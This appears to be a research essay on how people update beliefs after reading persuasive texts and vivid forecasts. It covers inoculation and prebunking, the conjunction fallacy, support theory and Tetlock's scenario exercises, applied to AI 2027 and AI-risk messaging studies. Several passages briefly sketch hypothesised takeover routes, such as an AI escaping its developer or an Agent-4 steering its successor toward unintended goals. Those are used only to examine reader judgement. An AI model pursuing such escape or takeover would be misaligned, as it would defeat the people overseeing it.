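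In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. The attack came two to seven days after the first reading. Belief then fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, compared with 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. About a quarter of the advantage over reading nothing arose because the inoculated students started with slightly weaker beliefs. That advantage was not statistically significant for one of the two truisms, which was about antibiotics.

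In 2010, the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted attacks about 0.43 standard deviations better than people who had read nothing, and about 0.22 better than people who had read supportive messages. The protection seemed to weaken after about two weeks. They found no significant difference in protection between objections the message had refuted and other objections. This is better evidence than McGuire's single experiment, and McGuire also mentions earlier studies that found some protection against new objections.

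### From climate change to games and videos

Sander van der Linden and colleagues applied the theory to climate change in a 2017 experiment with 2,167 Americans. Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of this agreement by about 20 percentage points. Other people saw only a website claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition rejecting the idea, and their estimates fell by 9 points. When people saw both messages, the effects cancelled out.

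Before seeing the petition, some people also read a warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public about scientific agreement. Their estimates rose by about 6.5 points overall. The rise was about 13 points, or about two thirds of the original effect, among people who also read a detailed refutation explaining that some signatures were fake and that very few signers were climate scientists.

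Also in 2017, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested whether inoculation could prevent polarization. Misleading information about scientific agreement made supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans cause global warming, and made people with little support for free markets more likely to accept it. Explaining beforehand how tobacco companies had used fake experts removed this effect, even though the explanation did not mention the climate. This suggests that readers can sometimes apply a lesson about a misleading technique to a new subject.

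Jon Roozenbeek and van der Linden built an online game, Bad News, around such techniques. Players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn to discredit opponents, impersonate others, use emotional language, deepen divisions between groups, invent conspiracy theories and provoke outrage. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that more than a million people have played it. Researchers call such training "prebunking", a term that also covers refuting a specific false claim in advance.

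Fransen and colleagues point out that the game differs from McGuire's classic inoculation, which strengthens a particular belief by answering objections to it. The game teaches people to spot manipulation on any topic, but recognizing that a message is manipulative may not stop it from influencing them.

Roozenbeek and colleagues later made short videos about manipulation techniques and showed them as advertisements on YouTube. In a 2022 field experiment, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognizing a technique within a day of watching. A larger campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European Parliament elections. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of only 1.53 percent in the field. The researchers also tested the videos in surveys of 19,735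 people aged 45 and over. Compared with people who had watched a football video, viewers were roughly 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations better at distinguishing manipulative posts from ordinary ones and at deciding what they would share.

These results come from asking people directly about manipulation or about what they would share. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) instead had people scroll through a simulated feed and watch a video about emotional manipulation partway through. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts when all of them used emotional manipulation, but not when the researchers added posts that used other techniques or when the feed consisted of real tweets. Emotional tweets are not always manipulative, so viewers may have had good reason to keep sharing the real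 ones. The result for the mixed feed is harder to explain this way, and suggests that people don't use the lesson much without a prompt.

### Better judgement or more distrust

The main criticism of prebunking is that it may make people doubt everything. Signal detection theory separates this from better judgement. It uses two figures: hits, the true items that a person believes, and false alarms, the false items that they believe. Suppose someone judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, before training and after training that has one of two effects:

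| | True headlines believed (hits) | False headlines believed (false alarms) | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| After training that only adds distrust | 60 | 20 | 140 |

Belief in false headlines halves in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at those would count both as successes. A common measure of discrimination is

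d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It rises from 1.10 to 1.68 in the second row, but is still 1.10 in the third, because the person has only become more reluctant to call anything true. Extra distrust does more harm when most news is true, as it is for most people. If 90 of every 100 headlines were true, the distrustful person's correct judgements would fall from 78 to 62.

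*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyses five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made people more distrustful but no better at telling true news from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four replications with a total of 353 Canadian students. Playing Bad News lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations, but also in true ones by 0.51.

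The game's developers and their colleagues have replied in two papers. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback after the game. This improved discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations in an experiment with 2,558 people, according to figures that Seabrooke and colleagues compiled. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more distrustful overall.

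*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the distrust may come from the experiments' design. The Canadian students, for example, rated 24 false tweets and only 8 true ones, and people who see mostly false items may reasonably become suspicious. The excess of false tweets cannot fully explain the distrust, because a comparison group that played Tetris rated the same mix and became only slightly more distrustful.

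The strongest result in favour of Bad News came from a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in this ability or in distrust.

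Their sample was large enough to reliably detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, but it might well have missed one of 0.2, which Biddlestone and colleagues cite as the average in another meta-analysis. A small average benefit would fit most of the evidence on both sides, and particular games could still mainly add distrust. Van der Linden co-wrote the favourable reanalysis, and two of the critics ran the Indian replication, so a test that both sides design together would be valuable.

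### Refuting a claim before or after

McGuire's 1961 experiment also included students who read the attack before the refutation. Their belief scores averaged 12.31, compared with 12.16 for those who read the refutation first, so the order made almost no difference.

In *Corrections vs. Prebunking*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues compared two ways of answering false claims of election fraud in the United States. They surveyed the same panel three times between October 2022 and January 2023, starting with 3,772 people before the midterm elections. One group read about Republican judges and officials who had confirmed that the 2020 presidential election was legitimate. A second group read a warning about claims they might hear in 2022, with explanations of how election security worked. A third group read about unrelated subjects such as cooking.

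Both kinds of message raised confidence in the 2020 vote count and belief that Joe Biden had rightfully won. Only the prebunking message raised confidence in the coming 2022 count, and only the correction lowered the number of seats in Congress that people expected fraud to decide. By December, the prebunking message had lowered people's estimates of how many seats fraud had decided, while the correction had no detectable effect. In January, neither message detectably changed those estimates, but both raised confidence in the 2022 count.

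At best, this shows that the effects of prebunking last slightly longer. The two messages also differed in their sources, their content and the election they discussed, so the experiment cannot show whether it is better to refute a claim early. Most participants had probably heard fraud claims for years, so the prebunking was partly a correction. In another of the experiments, Carey and colleagues removed the warning from the prebunking message and found that it worked just as well, so its effect seems to have come mostly from the facts.

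A cleaner test is to give people the same information at different times. In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues labelled headlines as true or false just before, during or just after people read them. A week later, people who had seen the labels afterwards were the most accurate. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite another study from that year with the opposite result, so it is still unclear which timing is better.

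### When neither side is known to be false

Researchers usually inoculate people against claims they consider false, but the method can also protect mistaken beliefs. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, advice doctors no longer give. Nobody knows yet whether *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* is closer to the truth, so making readers resistant to either one could keep them from a correct view.

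A counter-scenario can inoculate people against the takeover scenario before they read it. Suppose a doubtful reader sees a dismissive summary of *AI 2027* in which AI takes over because computers keep getting faster, along with the rebuttal that faster computers cannot build factories or win elections. The original makes a different argument, in which AI systems speed up AI research and develop goals that nobody intended, but the reader may still apply the rebuttal when they later read it. If the summary also warned that the authors use a gripping story to frighten people, the reader may treat vivid details as manipulation.

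In Bayesian terms, this reader gives the scenario a smaller likelihood ratio. If the summary cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5, a reader who starts at 20 percent ends at 27 percent instead of 43. The smaller update is an improvement if the summary identified a real flaw, and a mistake if it misrepresented the argument.

The same thing can happen to worried readers who first learn about *AI as Normal Technology* from a critic's summary. If people on both sides read their own side's rebuttals first, they may then give the opposing text less weight than their own side's. Readers A and B polarized after reading the same two texts because they weighted them this way, though here the unequal weighting would come from having read the rebuttals first.

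Experiments support parts of this account. Refuting weak objections protects truisms, and the climate studies extend the effect to a subject that divides the public. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) also found support for inoculation on a contested belief when people had to defend it in a group. But *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels* (Isaacs and Atkins, 1972) found that McGuire's predictions held for a truism people cared little about but not for one they cared about more. Readers with strong views on AI might therefore respond differently from McGuire's students.

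The idea that a weak summary protects readers against a stronger original is an inference, and none of these experiments used forecasts or a story as long as *AI 2027*. If protection covers only the objections a message refutes, as in McGuire's 1961 results, a summary that leaves out the best arguments should offer little protection against them. If it extends to new objections, as Banas and Rains found, even a poor summary could protect readers. Believers in conspiracy theories who said they had heard weak counterarguments were slightly harder for an AI to persuade, but that was only a fragile correlation.

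A dismissive summary could also make readers more open to the argument it dismisses. It lowers their expectations, and an argument that is better than they expected gives them a reason to change their minds. They may also stop trusting whoever wrote the summary. This too is untested for AI scenarios.

Researchers could test both possibilities by randomly assigning people to read a fair summary of *AI 2027* with a rebuttal, a dismissive summary, or an unrelated text. A few days later, half of each group would read the scenario. Everyone would estimate the chance of an AI takeover at the start, after the first text and at the end. Results from the people who did not read the scenario would show how much of the final difference between the groups came from the summary alone.

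That experiment would measure resistance, but it could not show whether readers had become better judges, because nobody yet knows which forecasts for 2035 are correct. To test readers' judgement, researchers could take several arguments from the scenario and write two versions of each, one sound and one with a deliberate error in its reasoning. If a summary led readers to reject more of the flawed versions while still accepting the sound ones, it would have improved their judgement. If they rejected more of both, it would only have made them more distrustful.

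## How detailed scenarios raise the probability readers give to an event

Someone who rejects every argument in *AI 2027* may still finish it thinking that an AI takeover is more likely than they did before. The events in the story are invented, so under Bayes' rule they are not evidence. But people seldom calculate probabilities. They often use the availability heuristic, judging how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples or picture it happening. A story makes the event easier to picture, so readers may give it a higher probability.

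*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) shows that people can estimate a category to be larger than a broader one that contains it when its examples come to mind more easily. Some students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and others estimated how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, so the second number cannot be smaller. But words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. Given a minute to list examples, students wrote down an average of 6.4 of them, compared with 2.9 of the other kind.

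### Imagining an event

Earlier studies had found that people who explain how an event might happen come to think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, proposed that imagining the event might be enough to produce this effect. In an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election, those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined his opponent, Gerald Ford, winning. Both groups knew they were imagining the result because a researcher had told them to, so the exercise gave them no information about the election.

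In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who were asked to imagine enjoying a cable television service were also more likely to subscribe later. The cable result is weaker evidence about probability, because picturing the benefits may simply have made people want the service.

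### Details that make an event seem more likely

A detailed story can be more believable than a vague one even though it is less likely to come true. The probability that two things both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one alone. Judging the combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85 percent said Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

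The same thing happened with forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the probability of events in the following year. Some people saw only the outcome, and others saw it together with a possible cause. Students answered the question about the flood, and the other two went to people at a forecasting conference, many of whom used scenarios in their work. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

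| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

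Added detail seems to raise readers' estimates most when it explains the outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 percent of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had one at all. When the question combined his heart attack with a different man's age, only 29 percent made the same mistake.

Stories about AI takeover contain many causal links. *AI 2027* explains that OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because the company is racing to improve its AI, and that Agent-4 can shape its successor because it does the research. Each link makes the next event easier to believe but also adds something that could fail to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance of happening.

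Details can also raise readers' estimates of a general event, such as an AI takeover of any kind. Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate, from 1 to 9, how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, or a feminist bank teller. The average ratings were 3.3, 3.9 and 4.5. The first two descriptions mean the same thing, so just mentioning feminism made her seem more likely to be a bank teller. A reader asked about "an AI takeover, whether or not it happens as in *AI 2027*" might similarly give a higher probability than one asked only about an AI takeover.

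The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors in this research do not violate probability theory. People may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having people rate each description separately, which makes that reading less natural. Still, 82 percent rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent did so.

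Another limitation of the forecasting results is that different people rated the two versions, so the gap shows that at least one average was wrong, but not which. People asked only about a flood may have forgotten about earthquakes and given too low an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They point out that a story favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that could happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A takeover plan, for example, could fail for dozens of reasons, which would be hard to fit into one gripping story.

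### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the basic formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A and not B is

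P(A, not B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

The theory also assumes that support is subadditive, meaning that a general description has no more support than its parts have when added together. In Koehler and colleagues' example,

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

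Unpacking means replacing a general event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. It can make the event seem more likely by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten, or by drawing their attention to ones they already knew.

Suppose a reader's support for a takeover is 1 and their support for all other futures combined is 4. A takeover scenario then unpacks "takeover" into three routes with a total support of 1.5: an AI system escapes from its developer, an army gives AI control of its weapons, or people hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back. A counter-scenario then unpacks the other futures, for example into slow adoption, successful monitoring and an international agreement to limit AI, which raises their support from 4 to 6.

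| | Support for takeover | Support for other futures | Judged probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Takeover unpacked | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5/5.5 = 27% |
| Other futures unpacked too | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5/7.5 = 20% |

A counter-scenario can therefore offset a takeover scenario just by making the alternatives equally specific. Unlike a refutational two-sided message, it does not have to rebut the takeover scenario's arguments.

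A change from 20 to 27 percent is what Bayes' rule would give with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because the odds are the ratio of the two supports. So a researcher can't tell from the two estimates alone whether the reader found the scenario's arguments moderately convincing or just found it easier to think of ways a takeover could happen. The researcher could test this by giving some people the scenario and others only a list of its routes to takeover. If the list raised estimates as much as the scenario, the arguments probably had little effect.

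### Doctors who gave four outcomes a total of 164 percent

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 Stanford doctors, who estimate probabilities as part of their work. They told the doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. Doctors with the long list gave a total of 69 percent to the same possibilities, which their list divided into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". They also gave gastroenteritis only 16 percent, compared with 31 percent from doctors with the short list.

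In another experiment, each of 52 doctors in Tel Aviv judged one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack. These were the average estimates:

| Outcome | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the total should be 100 percent. The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, since every doctor knows a patient might live another ten years. Redelmeier and colleagues think the doctors gave too much weight to the outcome in the question and too little to the alternatives it left out.

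People do not overestimate the probability of every event. When the researchers asked one group of medical students how likely the same patient was to survive his hospital stay, the average answer was 78 percent. A second group, asked how likely he was to die there, gave an average of 21 percent, for a total of 99. Support theory predicts this because, when there are only two possibilities, asking about one makes the other obvious. So if researchers asked one group about a takeover and another about no takeover, the answers could add up to 100 percent even if a story had raised the first and lowered the second.

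The effect can extend to decisions. Other medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. Of these students, 20 percent recommended a brain scan when the case description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors themselves break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare them at a similar level of detail. Someone reading about AI would likewise compare the takeover routes with a list of specific ways people might keep control, rather than with "everything else". This makes the comparison fairer but cannot guarantee a correct answer, because someone still has to decide how finely to divide each side.

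### When listing examples fails or lowers the estimate

Support theory predicts that listing the parts of an event within one question raises people's estimate for the whole. This is the prediction that matters most for a single question about takeover, but the evidence for it is mixed. It is less certain than the well-established finding that people's estimates for separate parts add up to more than 100 percent. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing atypical ones lowered the estimate, which support theory in its existing form could not explain.

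Hadjichristidis and colleagues found in 1999 that listing examples of an event can lower the probability people give it. Students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Perhaps the examples led them to think about asthma and flu and to neglect heart disease and cancer, although "some other natural cause" includes both. In follow-up experiments, the same researchers repeatedly failed to raise estimates by listing examples, even representative ones. Other experiments have found a rise, so the effect probably depends on the examples and on how people understand the question.

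The estimate in the example above therefore need not rise from 20 to 27 percent. It might stay at 20 percent if the three routes were typical of what the reader already had in mind. If the routes seemed far-fetched, support for takeover might fall from 1 to 0.8, which would lower the estimate to 17 percent. *AI 2027* could have this effect on readers who find its biological weapons implausible and treat them as typical of takeovers in general.

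A counter-scenario that describes an unlikely treaty in great detail could also make readers less confident that humans will keep control, if they start to think that control depends entirely on the treaty. An author who wants to reassure readers might do better with ordinary examples, such as a company delaying a product until it passes safety tests.

Some evidence suggests that unpacking matters for people doing realistic planning tasks. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches estimated where a fictional missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability to the person being outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside it. The sample was small, but the task resembles reading one side's scenarios before estimating the probability of both sides' scenarios.

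### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Many consultants use scenarios to make clients less overconfident, by getting them to imagine futures they would otherwise ignore. The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts as part of the long forecasting study he describes in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had become independent. They estimated the probabilities of the outcomes before and after the exercise.

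According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before they considered the scenarios. Afterwards, the average total for Canada's possible futures was 158 percent. Tetlock thinks the total rose because each story was vivid and plausible, and experts found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind while following it. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for more detailed scenarios, and larger for scenarios about change than for those in which things stayed the same.

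Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own. Foxes were better forecasters in most of the study, but the scenarios affected them more, especially when the scenarios were about a country they specialized in. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theory. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs mostly returned to their earlier estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise. So foxes' corrected estimates could still reflect some of the scenarios' influence.

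The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. This is limited evidence against scenarios in general. If Tetlock had chosen a country that did break up, such as the Soviet Union, instead of Canada, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts. The impossible totals are a clearer sign of a problem, because they would be wrong whatever happened.

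These results suggest that open-minded readers who know a lot about AI may be especially susceptible to scenarios. They also suggest that a takeover scenario may have an advantage over a counter-scenario of the same length, because it describes more dramatic change. Tetlock's work does not directly test either prediction on AI scenarios.

Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios. In a later forecasting tournament, he and his colleagues trained people to imagine more futures and warned them against giving a set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with explicit estimates of how likely each one is.

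### When every future seems more likely

Someone who reads several AI scenarios may come to think each one more likely, although only one of them can happen. Koehler and colleagues produced this effect with two crime stories, each with four suspects, exactly one of whom was guilty. Participants estimated the probability that particular suspects were guilty, first after a short introduction and again after learning more about motives and alibis. The average probability rose for nearly every suspect and fell only for an artist who turned out to have an alibi. The sum of the four suspects' average probabilities rose from 167 to 194 percent in an embezzlement case and from 143 to 181 percent in a murder case.

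An earlier experiment by Robinson and Hastie suggests how this happens. People who read a clue pointing to one suspect raised their estimate for that suspect but usually left the others unchanged. The probabilities for all the suspects added up to roughly 150 percent with no incriminating clues, 250 percent with two and 430 percent with four. A reader of AI scenarios might similarly raise their estimate of a takeover after reading *AI 2027* and of slow progress after reading *AI as Normal Technology*, without lowering the other estimate either time.

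Koehler and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that people pay less attention to the alternatives when the possibility they are judging has more support. With four possibilities, they write the support for everything except A as

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)), where w = 1 − b × s(A).

Here w is the share of the alternatives' support that the person takes into account, and b sets how quickly w falls as support rises. Suppose b is 0.25 and each of four AI futures has a support of 1. Then w is 0.75, and each future gets 1/(1 + 0.75 × 3), or 31 percent. If detailed scenarios double the support for all four, w falls to 0.5 and each future gets 2/(2 + 0.5 × 6), or 40 percent. The four probabilities now add up to 160 percent, up from 123, even though the scenarios favoured no future over another. This formula predicted judgments about students' college subjects well, but for the crime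 stories it was not clearly better than a version in which w stayed constant.

Such a rise is neither polarization nor moderation, because it happens within each reader and need not change the disagreement between them. This table gives invented estimates for a worried and a doubtful reader, before and after they read scenarios about three possible futures:

| Future | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
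|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 60% → 70% | 10% → 20% |
| Fast progress, people keep control | 25% → 40% | 20% → 35% |
| Slow progress, people keep control | 15% → 30% | 70% → 80% |
| Total | 100% → 140% | 100% → 135% |

Both readers would seem more worried to a researcher who asked only about takeover, and reassured to one who asked only about slow progress. Each reader's probabilities are no longer coherent, even though the gap between the readers on takeover is still 50 percentage points, which looks like parallel updating.

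Dividing each reader's estimates by their total does not fully solve the problem. The worried reader's estimate of a takeover would become 50 percent and the doubtful reader's 15, so the gap would appear to shrink from 50 points to 35. But this apparent moderation would arise because adding similar amounts to all three futures and then rescaling pulls every estimate towards one third. A list with more or fewer futures would pull them towards a different figure.

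Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for all the probabilities together and requiring them to add up to 100 percent, so that readers who raise one must lower another. Asking about frequencies may also help. Koehler and colleagues asked some students for the probability that a person who had taken a French literature course was studying each of four social sciences, and the estimates totalled 157 percent. When they asked others what proportion of the social science students on the course were studying each subject, the total was 111 percent. But the next 25 years will happen only once, so readers may find a question about frequencies harder to answer for AI takeover than for a college course.

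## Studies of people who read or hear arguments about AI risk

A few researchers have tested how people respond to arguments about AI risk. Most gave people only a warning, with no opposing argument, and usually found that it made them slightly more worried. Because of their design, these studies can't show whether worried and doubtful people who read the same arguments would end up closer in their views or further apart.

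### Headlines, essays and articles

The largest experiments used news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three rounds in 2024 to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

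The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third round, and the rise there was 0.31 points, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second round, people who read the extinction headlines rated how much those harms would matter 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the larger third round.

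The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their clearest reported effect is still on the mixed question. Five headlines also contain very little argument.

Longer texts have had effects too. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes an experiment Scott Alexander ran with more than 3,000 readers of his blog. The last digit of their birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay on whether we live in a simulation. Birth dates are unrelated to views on AI, so this works much like random assignment. Average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned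 than readers of the placebo. There was no clear difference between the four essays. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

Only about 2 percent of these readers had never heard of the debate about AI risk. They also knew who was running the experiment and could guess what he hoped to find. One of them pointed out that people who had just read a warning might agree with it out of politeness, which readers of the placebo had no reason to do.

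The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of AI extinction risk, found a much larger change. According to *AI x risk in the news*, concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from *The Economist*. Alexander's readers mostly knew the arguments already, which may explain part of the difference. But some of the rise between the two surveys may also come from people guessing what the researchers wanted.

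Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it, and found little or no effect. They also gave a separate random group excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes. The 97 people in this group who passed a reading test came to view AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to takeover.

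The result for AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after the reading. They asked different questions each time about safety testing and loss of control, so a change in those answers could come from the wording. They also compared the answers of people who read the warnings with those people's earlier answers, although random assignment would have allowed a comparison with people who read neutral texts.

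### A near date and a vivid story

*AI 2027* describes events only a few years away, which might alarm people more than a distant danger would. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of timing in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three random groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, while a fourth group received no date (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

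Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. This would fit Noor and Yang's model of partial trust, in which people give less weight to messages that seem improbable. But the 2026 and 2030 dates may have had nearly the same effect and just missed statistical significance. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found a modest rise in worry about unemployment. The experiment therefore shows that a nearer date did not alarm people much more, but it is weak evidence that a distant date alarms them more.

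None of the groups became much more supportive of policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. They had read only a short forecast about jobs, whereas *AI 2027* tells a story about takeover and gives detailed reasons for its dates. Readers today might also find a near date easier to believe than readers did in early 2024.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing a scenario. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied machine learning, and 111 took part, about two thirds of them academics. Each read one of four passages, assigned at random. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of the problem of controlling AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy about several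 technologies, and a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The sample was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing just the final answers of two groups that size is likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A typical text in Coppock's survey experiments has an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

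The comments Field collected reveal more about why experts resisted. One expert called the reading "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that it extended a trend from a graph, and argued that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. These readers objected to the forecasting method, so a more vivid story would probably not have persuaded them.

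### Messages that people find compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI make people act, which is a different question from which warnings change their beliefs. They did the study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, and they say they want to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

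This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message persuades people. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought extinction was, before or after seeing the messages. They also did not test their explanation for the ranking, which is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They may be right that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public partly because readers have no intuition for the exponential growth it describes, but nobody in the study read the scenario.

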